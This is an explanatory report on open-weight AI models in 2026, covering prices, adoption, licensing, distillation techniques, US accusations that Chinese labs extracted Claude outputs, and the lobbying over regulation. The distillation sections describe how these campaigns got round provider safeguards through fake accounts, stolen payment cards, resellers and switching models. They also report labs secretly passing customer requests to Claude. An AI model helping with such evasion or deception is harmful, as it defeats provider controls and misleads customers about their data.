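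The best open-weight models are less of a bargain. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Willison. That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Chinese developers have also raised prices. DeepSeek increased its peak-hour price for V4-Pro by 350%, according to *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Huxiu. Even if AISI's $1.19 run predates that increase, it would still cost only about $5.40 at peak hours.

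### Who uses them

Chinese models account for much of the use of open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 models and found that total downloads of Chinese models had passed those of American models by August 2025. By March 2026, the Chinese lead was more than 400 million downloads. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, since a hosting company can download a model once and serve a million customers, while an automated test might download it every night.

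*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44% of papers from 2026 that relied on a single family of language models used an open-weight one. Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use. Google's Gemma appeared in only 1.9% of papers and OpenAI's gpt-oss in 0.7%. Among papers that used several families, 87.2% included an open-weight one, but many of these papers compare models, so including one doesn't show that the researchers preferred it.

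American companies also build on Chinese models. The coding company Cursor acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Together AI, Fireworks, DigitalOcean, Modal, Baseten and DeepInfra all offer Kimi K3, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成*. Several run it on their own hardware, so their customers' requests don't have to go to Moonshot.

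Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive automated work. That seems plausible, because a company that runs a simple task millions of times cares about price and may not need the most capable model.

### Why buyers still pay for closed models

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, from May to September 2025. They did so although they cost about six times as much as open models on average. One might expect open-weight models to take most of the market if they are a few months behind and much cheaper. At those usage and price figures, closed models would take 96% of the revenue (0.8 × 6, divided by 0.8 × 6 + 0.2), which is roughly the share the study observed.

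They then looked for cases in which a customer used a closed model even though an open one scored higher and cost less. Moving all that use to the better open model would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Scaling this up to the whole market, they estimated a saving of $24.8 billion for 2025, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion depending on the method.

Nagle and Yue offer several explanations. A company that switches may have to rewrite its instructions and test its product again. Buyers may also trust a familiar brand, be wary of foreign models, or not know that a cheaper model exists. The data can't show how much each reason matters.

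Some of these customers may have known that the closed model was better for their purposes. Nagle and Yue could compare only prices and benchmark scores, and they acknowledge that buyers care about other things. If open-weight models do worse on unfamiliar tasks than on public tests, as the private benchmarks suggest, part of the supposed saving would have come from buying a worse product. The $24.8 billion is also an extrapolation from a marketplace that handles just under 1% of the total business. It is best read as a sign that price and public scores explain only part of what people buy, and less as an estimate of what companies could have saved.

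The OpenRouter sample could overstate or understate the use of open models. Nagle told MIT Sloan that the site attracts people more willing than most to try open models, so closed models may have an even larger share elsewhere. But the data leave out models that people run on their own machines, which is normally possible only with open models. They also leave out chatbot subscriptions and fine-tuned models. The data end before Kimi K3 and the price rises of 2026, so the sixfold difference in price may no longer hold.

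### How developers of open-weight models earn money

Developers of open models can't charge for weights that anyone may copy, so they usually sell access through their own API, installation and support for businesses, and finished products such as chatbots and coding tools. Zhipu raised its API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026 and use still grew by 400%, according to Huxiu, so a developer can give away its weights and still expand its API business.

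Hosting companies can sell the same open model as its developer, and by default they keep the revenue. This is still partly an advantage for Moonshot, because other companies' chips can serve demand that Moonshot can't. Scientific American reported that Moonshot was so short of computing power that it stopped taking new subscribers within days of announcing K3.

Moonshot is therefore trying to collect a share of what cloud companies earn from its K3 model. It was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting K3, according to a Reuters report carried in Slashdot's *China's Moonshot In Talks With Microsoft, Amazon, Google Over K3 Revenue Sharing* (2026). Moonshot wanted up to 30% of their revenue from the model, according to Wallstreetcn. It would get this money without buying any chips to serve those customers. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not settled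 how to calculate the revenue, how to check the number of tokens sold or what usage data Moonshot would see. Some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar agreements.

Moonshot's bargaining power comes from the K3 licence, which requires large hosting companies to reach a separate agreement. Alibaba added a revenue condition to the licence of its largest Qwen3.8 model but kept a smaller version under Apache 2.0, so that developers can still start for free. MiniMax, which had banned commercial use of its M2.7 model, loosened its terms for M3 and allowed commercial use up to $20 million in revenue.

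So far these conditions have led to more negotiations than income. SiliconFlow, the largest independent Chinese company that hosts models, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025, according to Huxiu, well below the thresholds. That leaves only the big cloud companies worth charging, but they can also host competing models on easier terms.

Amazon and Nvidia have less need to earn money from their models because they can profit from cloud services or chips. Amazon released its model Ergo a few months after closing its AGI lab. Lambert says Amazon's chief executive had told investors that customers wanted a good open model and worried about depending on China. Ergo nevertheless came with a revenue-sharing licence, so other companies can't profit from it without conditions.

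### Why some developers stop publishing

A developer's reasons for publishing weights can weaken as its models improve. A company with a mediocre model has few paying customers to lose and can gain attention by giving the model away. Once people are willing to pay for the model, publishing the weights lets any hosting company sell the same product. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* lists API use, subscriptions and fine-tuning for businesses as things a closed developer can charge for instead.

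Giving a model away to sell something else, such as chips or cloud services, works while the model is a small expense. But Interconnects argues that this strategy starts to fail as the cost of a model rises from a hundred million dollars towards a trillion. Sales of the other products would have to grow enormously to pay for the model.

Meta and Alibaba became known for open weights and then kept important models private. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through an API in September 2025, and Meta did the same with Muse Spark in April 2026. But Meta published the weights of a later Muse Spark model in October, and Alibaba published its largest Qwen3.8 model with the revenue condition attached. Conditional licences give companies a middle option between giving a flagship model away and keeping it closed, but Lambert says it is still unclear whether revenue sharing works for the developers that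 have tried it. If it doesn't, they will have to find another way to pay for the next model or keep its weights private.

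## Distillation: training one model on another's outputs

A developer that keeps its weights private still sends its model's answers to customers, and a competitor can train its own model on those answers, which is called distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government accused several Chinese companies, most of them known for open-weight models, of distilling American models on a huge scale. How much those companies gained is disputed and depends partly on what a student can learn from text alone.

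### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A language model gives every possible next word a probability before it picks one. (Models really work with tokens, but whole words are easier to follow.) Anyone who runs the teacher on their own computers can record all these probabilities and train the student to match them. If p(w) is the teacher's probability for a word w, and q(w) is the student's, training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

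D = Σ p(w) × ln( p(w) / q(w) )

The sum covers every word in the vocabulary, and the training software adds up D over every position in the text. D is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described distillation in 2015. In an example from MindStudio, a software vendor, a teacher model that recognises handwritten digits gives an image a 90% chance of being a 2 and small chances of being a 3 or a 7. The small probabilities show the student model which digits look alike, which it could not learn from the label "2" alone.

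An API customer usually receives only text. The student then treats the teacher's answer as an example to imitate, and training reduces a different quantity:

L = −Σ ln q(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the word at position t in the teacher's answer. L falls as the student gives a higher probability to each of these words, given the words before it. Developers use the same objective when they fine-tune a model on human-written answers.

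Suppose a sentence begins "She took the tablet with some" and only three words can come next.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from the probabilities | Push from the text "water" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| juice | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| milk | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The last two columns show how far one training step moves the student's internal score for each word, before the software scales the step. Each value is the target probability minus the student's probability. When the target comes from the text, it is 1 for "water" and 0 for the other two words. In this example, D is about 0.24 and L is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

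Both methods raise the student's probability for "water" and lower it for "milk". But training on the text also lowers the probability for "juice", which was already too low, because one answer doesn't show that the teacher gave "juice" a one-in-five chance. If the customer asked the same question 1,000 times, the teacher would write "juice" about 200 times, and the average adjustment would be close to the one from training on the probabilities. Doing that for every word of a long answer would cost too much.

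Text can still transfer a lot, including facts, style, the steps of a solution and the order in which an agent uses its tools, but not reasoning that the provider hides. Neither method gives the student's developer the teacher's weights or training data, and a small student may be unable to reproduce what a large teacher does. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert writes that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

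He also points to a limit on distillation that matters more now that developers improve their best models with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Most of the computing goes into the student's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. A teacher can still write the tasks or mark the attempts, so API access helps here too.

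### Four practices with one name

Developers need no permission to distil their own models, and they routinely do so to make smaller, cheaper versions. These sometimes perform very well. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus model, largely because Anthropic had distilled it from internal versions of Opus. Chinese companies also distil their own models. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of technical notes on Hugging Face, Moonshot trained nine specialist versions of K3 and then used them as teachers for the final model. In this method, the student writes the text and the teachers rate each word, which requires the teachers' word probabilities that an API usually withholds. Interconnects reports that Zhipu also used distillation between stages of GLM-5's training.

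Other developers distil with permission. A permissive licence lets anyone train on an open-weight model's outputs, and anyone who downloads the model can also see the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that strong open-weight models remove the need to distil from Claude or GPT. If so, closing off the American APIs will matter less over time.

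A customer that pays full price under its own name can still break the terms of service. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Academics and small American developers used to worry about such clauses, but by February 2026 no company had acted against any of the smaller developers, according to Lambert.

The accusations of 2026 mainly concern a more serious practice, collecting a model's outputs covertly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes this happening on an industrial scale through networks of fake accounts, often opened with stolen payment cards or using stolen API keys. Lambert agrees that companies should stop this abuse, but in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* he objects to the phrase "distillation attack", arguing that it will make people suspicious of a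 technique that universities and businesses need.

Buying transcripts doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A buyer can train on Claude's outputs this way without needing an account for that purpose or agreeing to any terms.

### The accusations and the replies

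In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the laboratories had used resellers who spread requests over many accounts, in one case more than 20,000 at once. Anthropic identified the laboratories from network addresses, payment details and account data, none of which outsiders can check. Some of the account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

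The company's September report covers more laboratories and much larger numbers.

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days |

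Not all of these exchanges became training examples. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its 3.4 million to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic also reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If that is right, any confidential data in those requests also went to Anthropic without the customers' knowledge.

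On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memo on "adversarial distillation". Fudan University describes the memo as the point at which a technical dispute became a policy one. On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. He gave no details of how the government knew, and Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment before publication, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. Kratsios also said that legitimate distillation had a vital role in open innovation. Distinguishing it from adversarial distillation could allow the government to act against Chinese companies without restricting open models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

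In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), repeated the charge about Fable in a joint advisory. Anthropic's own report from that month gives the charge only limited support. It describes Moonshot's campaign as targeting Opus models, and names only Zhipu, which gave up, as targeting Fable. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic didn't publish. Willison was discussing the announcement of Fable 5 on 10 June, about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3, so data from Fable could probably have affected only the last stages of K3's training.

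Parts of the agencies' advisory are careless. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its teachers for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. Its list of teachers for Moonshot's models includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose licence permits distillation. These mistakes don't refute the main accusation, for which Anthropic offers more specific evidence, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

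China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). Its spokesperson called the accusations baseless and said they lacked evidence and legal backing. The spokesperson also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. After the September advisory, the ministry threatened countermeasures and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

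The charge of a double standard holds only if the American companies also broke rules, and many Chinese models have licences that permit distillation. The ministry also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to depend on them, but distillation can be fast. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

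### The defences of October 2026

The most valuable text for distillers is the reasoning a model writes before it replies, because a student model learns more from a worked solution than from a bare answer. Google hid Gemini's reasoning from users early on, probably to keep it from distillers, although researchers had been building on it, according to Lambert. By September Claude was summarising its reasoning, and Anthropic was using software to detect extraction and asking suspicious customers to prove their identity.

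On 12 October Anthropic announced stronger protections for Claude's reasoning. Early evidence suggested that they had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes this as a 10- to 100-fold fall in reasoning tokens. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts and put the false-alarm rate below 0.1%, according to 杨's *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (2026).

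Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. Even a large reduction might leave distillers with plenty of data. If it applied evenly to a campaign the size of Alibaba's, between 1.5 million and 15 million exchanges would remain, and the higher number is close to the February total for all three laboratories. Anthropic's research found that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. Distillers can also switch models, as Zhipu's staff did when Fable's safeguards got in their way and they turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model.

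The security agencies also recommended that providers subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation. This could spoil the data without alerting the person collecting it, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and might never find out. In June Anthropic indicated that its own measures against distillation would be visible to users.

### How much distillation explains

In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that distillation takes much less computing than training a model from scratch, so it lets Chinese companies build better models than their limited supply of chips would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. The security agencies go further and call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development.

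The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence. Scale shows how much effort a company made, but a company might make that effort for a modest gain if the data is cheap.

Lambert used the February figures to try to estimate how much the developers gained. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. His own team used about 20 billion tokens of example answers to fine-tune OLMo 3, so 150 billion or more could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. Overall, he judged distillation useful but not crucial, and most useful for skills a laboratory had not yet developed.

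The September figures weaken the part of his argument that rests on volume. At the same length per exchange, Alibaba alone would have collected between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. That length is a guess and may be much too high, since the agencies describe the total for six companies only as "billions of tokens".

Kimi K3 is the hardest model to reconcile with the view that distillation explains most Chinese progress. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that he didn't think distillation could explain away K3's performance, and that Lambert also thought people were overstating distillation's effect. Ball's view carries some weight because his employer competes with Moonshot and would benefit if people saw K3 as a copy. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive of the model-ranking company Arena,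 told The Information that K3 suggested Chinese laboratories "might actually just be really good at developing models". K3 ranked first on Arena's coding leaderboard, but that ranking doesn't show how Moonshot achieved the result.

Amodei and Lambert agree more than the public argument suggests. Like Amodei, Lambert regards API access as a substitute for scarce chips, and Amodei doesn't claim that copying is all the Chinese companies do. They disagree about how far behind those companies would be without copying. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the American outputs and compare the results. Moonshot could do this for K3, but outsiders don't have its data. On the public evidence, distillation probably shortens the lag, but nobody can say by how many months.

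Amodei's claim that distillers can't catch up is also open to doubt. A student model that only imitates its teacher will usually remain weaker, but Chinese companies also use reinforcement learning. Lambert cites Sonnet and Opus to argue that a student can overtake its teacher, though he thinks the Chinese companies' models are unlikely to do so.

### What the law might forbid

American developers could sue over distillation for breach of contract, theft of trade secrets or copyright infringement.

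A developer's most direct legal claim is breach of contract, because its terms of service forbid distillation. The developer would have to show that the defendant had accepted those terms and that the breach had caused a loss. Somebody who only bought transcripts from a reseller may have no contract with the developer. A defendant could also argue that federal copyright law overrides a contract term against copying. A federal court in California accepted a similar argument in 2024, when X sued the data-collection company Bright Data.

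US trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids acquiring that information by improper means, including misrepresentation, but allows reverse engineering. Answers that a company sells to the public are hard to describe as secret. A model's hidden reasoning is a better candidate for protection, especially when someone uses a false identity to extract it. The number of answers collected might also matter. In Compulife v. Newman (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect insurance quotes from a public website could be improper because of the amount taken, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

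Copyright looks like the weakest legal ground for a claim against a distiller. A distiller doesn't copy the teacher's weights or code, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. Text that Claude wrote without much human direction may therefore have no copyright owner.

Using stolen payment cards and API keys is illegal whatever the thief does with the answers, so the strongest legal cases might have little to do with distillation. But an American judgment would be hard to enforce against a company in China. This is partly why American developers have turned to their government, which has threatened sanctions.

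Critics also object that the accusers built their own models from other people's work. CyberScoop notes that American developers trained on material from across the internet, mostly without consent or payment, and that many of the resulting lawsuits continue. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion.

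Anthropic can answer that distillers use fraud and build direct competitors to the model they copy. Authors made similar complaints about Anthropic, because it had used pirated books and its models can write text that competes with their work. This comparison doesn't excuse the use of stolen payment cards. It is a stronger argument against the broader claim that learning from someone else's output is theft, because American developers have defended their own training on the opposite principle. Companies that signed the July 2026 letter on open models also defended distillation as a common technique.

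## What each side asks of government, and whose interests it serves

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, US officials again discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models. Within two weeks, Anthropic, a group of technology companies, and more than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories had published separate statements on what the government should do. The companies' letter and Anthropic's reply have more in common than the dispute around them suggested. Critics have accused both sides of presenting their business interests as public policy.

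### The open-weights letter

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* appeared on 24 July 2026 with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X.

The list of signatories had grown to 235 companies by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Microsoft's copy of the letter lists as signatories OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

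The letter's signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, to invest in shared datasets, tools and testing methods, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They argue that open weights speed innovation and help defenders against hackers. They concede that open weights also carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer has no control over weights after release and modified versions are hard to trace, but they conclude that prohibition is the wrong response.

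They also defend distillation as a normal way to improve and test models. They consider unlawful extraction from closed models a legitimate concern, but want it addressed through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" rather than broad limits on the technique.

The letter doesn't specify what would make a restriction premature, or how dangerous a model would have to be to justify one. It doesn't mention China, although the restrictions under discussion concerned Chinese models, and it takes no position on compulsory testing. This vagueness probably helped it attract organisations as different as Mozilla and Palantir. It also lets a company sign the letter and still want the government to test powerful models. OpenAI, for example, was asking for a national framework under which the government would evaluate new models quickly.

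### Anthropic's reply

Three days later Anthropic published a statement by Amodei, who wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or repression. He also worries that people will use capable models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models themselves may have goals their developers did not intend.

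Amodei argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open-weight models would not help with the military threat from hostile governments or the risk of biological attacks. A hostile government can train a model in secret and give it only to its army, and legitimate American businesses are unlikely to plan biological attacks.

He asks for other measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling.
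- It should act against industrial-scale distillation.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to pass through safety testing before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. Amodei thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since China also has an interest in preventing them.

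Of these measures, testing could affect open-weight models the most. A closed model can pass a test partly because its developer filters requests and watches for suspicious accounts. Somebody testing an open-weight model has to consider what people could do with it after removing its safeguards. The same pass mark could therefore block the release of one model's weights but let a company sell access to an equally capable model.

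Amodei says that tests should establish whether open models pose more risk, and that nobody should decide this beforehand. This is reasonable, but the consequences depend on what happens to a model that fails. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier releases that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Under such a law, the government could block the strongest open-weight models one by one without banning them as a category.

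In reply, Amodei accepts much of the letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and give customers more control. But Amodei rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

### The petition on slowing down

In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, individual employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worry that AI may soon do most AI research, and that progress would then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

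The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the petition doesn't call for a slowdown now and that its signatories disagree about when one would be right. The petition had 1,324 signatures by 2 August. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

Support varied between companies. On the first day, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to a count reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The percentages are rough because they rely on LinkedIn for the number of employees, but the differences are large.

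The petition doesn't mention open weights, but any slowdown would have to include the companies that publish them. If the leading closed developers paused for six months and Moonshot carried on, Moonshot would have twice the time it needed to make up a three-month lag. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have a commercial reason to want an international arrangement. There is also a safety reason to want one, because a purely American slowdown would do little about the danger the petition describes.

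### Where the positions overlap

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed on 14 July that the industry pay for a standards body, under federal oversight, to test frontier models before release. Testing would be voluntary at first and could become binding, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI, opposes requiring companies to get approval before they release a model. He wants the government to deal with particular risks "in a targeted way".

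| Measure | Who asks for it | Do the camps agree? |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on open-weight models as a category | The letter's signatories and Anthropic | Yes |
| Targeted action against unlawful extraction from closed models | The letter's signatories and Anthropic | Yes in principle, though they may disagree about what counts as unlawful |
| Computing, datasets and testing tools for start-ups and researchers | The letter's signatories | Anthropic's reply takes no position |
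| Tighter controls on chip sales to China | Anthropic | The letter doesn't mention them |
| Compulsory testing of the most capable models | Anthropic; Hassabis would start with voluntary tests | The letter doesn't mention it; Sacks opposes approval before release |
| Tools for slowing frontier development | The petition's signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic | The letter doesn't mention them |

Google signed the letter about ten days after the head of its AI laboratory proposed testing, so signing it does not prove that a company opposes testing. The camps disagree mostly about how much power the tester should have, and less about whether open-weight models should exist.

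### Would closed developers gain?

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to serve themselves at the public's expense. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Opponents of SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had made similar complaints. In July 2026 Sacks extended the charge to OpenAI and wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition".

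His accusation depends on three premises, each of which needs its own evidence: that closed developers would gain from restrictions on open models, that they lobby for such restrictions, and that their safety reasons are a pretext.

Closed developers would gain from a ban on Chinese open-weight models. On OpenRouter in 2025, their models cost about six times as much as open ones, and buyers with fewer cheap alternatives have less bargaining power. Amodei himself says that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. A ban would also help some of the companies that signed the letter, because a business that gave up Kimi K3 could move to Nvidia's Nemotron or, since October, to Muse Spark Open.

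The gain from compulsory testing is harder to judge. A test costs roughly the same whoever built the model, so it is a bigger burden for a small company. Suppose testing costs $5 million per model. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), so it would hardly notice the expense. A start-up with $10 million in the bank would spend half its money testing one model.

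Amodei responds that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost, or apply only to the most capable models. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, considers this the right structure.

The exemptions protect start-ups and universities, which were never Anthropic's most serious competitors. Moonshot is one of those, and a rule for the most capable models would apply to models like K3. American regulators can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights in China, but they could stop American cloud companies from hosting an untested model and directly control what Meta or Nvidia publishes. A badly designed rule might therefore burden American open-weight developers more than the Chinese ones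 that prompted it.

Sacks says that a licensing agency would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. Kahn replies that safety rules needn't destroy competition, and notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite extensive regulation. This comparison is weak because a restaurant is cheap to open. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so losing even one competitor matters. Kahn's other example, the car industry, is closer. It has safety rules and is somewhat concentrated, though he attributes the concentration mainly to causes other than the rules.

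Government control can also hurt the companies that ask for it. In June 2026 the White House pointed to a security flaw in Anthropic's models, and the company disputed how serious it was. The resulting export controls forced Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks. If officials had permanent power to block releases, Anthropic could not count on them to use it only against other companies.

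### What the companies lobby for

The most direct evidence of lobbying for a ban on open-source models comes from Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. An anonymous source close to the administration said that leading AI laboratories "or their allies" approached the administration with an idea for such a ban every three to five months.

This is serious if true, but it is one person's account. The source didn't name a company, and "allies" could include investors, think tanks or former employees acting on their own. The administration was divided over the issue, and sources in such a dispute may have reasons to make the other side look bad. The article also describes several restrictions that some officials considered and others stopped, but it doesn't show that a laboratory proposed any of them.

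Anthropic's denial covers only bans. It doesn't rule out lobbying for rules that would in practice keep some open-weight models off the market, and Anthropic has openly lobbied for strict rules. In Massachusetts, it supported a bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

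That article reports that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Its headline overstates the evidence about OpenAI, whose spokesperson said that advances in Chinese models "are not an argument against openness". OpenAI signed the letter two or three days later.

Critics of OpenAI also cite Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before joining the company. Shortly after the K3 announcement, Ball wrote on X that the administration would eventually decide its best strategy was to make Chinese models legally risky to use. He said it only had to "direct every agency to issue soft law that creates FUD", according to The Stack's *Concerns grow that the US might actually "ban" open AI*. Soft law is official guidance without the force of a statute, and FUD stands for fear, uncertainty and doubt. For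 example, a bank might drop a Chinese model after an official warning, even though using it remained legal.

Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture. Ball replied that he wasn't recommending such a policy, which he called "ill-justified soft-law discouragement", as quoted in Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). His original post reads more like a prediction than a request. But he isn't neutral, having also written that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", in a post quoted by Scientific American. These comments show that a senior OpenAI employee disliked the prospect of open models winning and understood how the government could discourage them, but not that OpenAI asked the government to do so.

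The public record therefore supports the claim that Anthropic lobbies for compulsory testing, which could restrict some open-weight models. The claim that either company lobbies for a ban rests mainly on the anonymous source.

### Where the political money goes

Both sides of the AI regulation debate spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

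Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. Perplexity has also contributed, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

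Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to it in February (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026), and Amodei personally gave $1 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic gave its money to a linked non-profit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a group that receives money for its other work can spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns.

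AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, according to Gage. Groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that favour safety rules or oppose the AI industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker that puts the total at $79 million. Meta set up its own committees, and the online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists two that together held $65 million but were dormant.

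OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave to the same network as the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, one of the letter's original signatories, while Anthropic supported the network's opponents. Brockman's gifts are personal and may not reflect OpenAI's policy, but this split makes it less likely that the two companies are working together to buy regulation that would suppress open models. The donors disagree mainly about how strictly to regulate AI in general, and the sums are weak evidence of what any of them wants for open weights.

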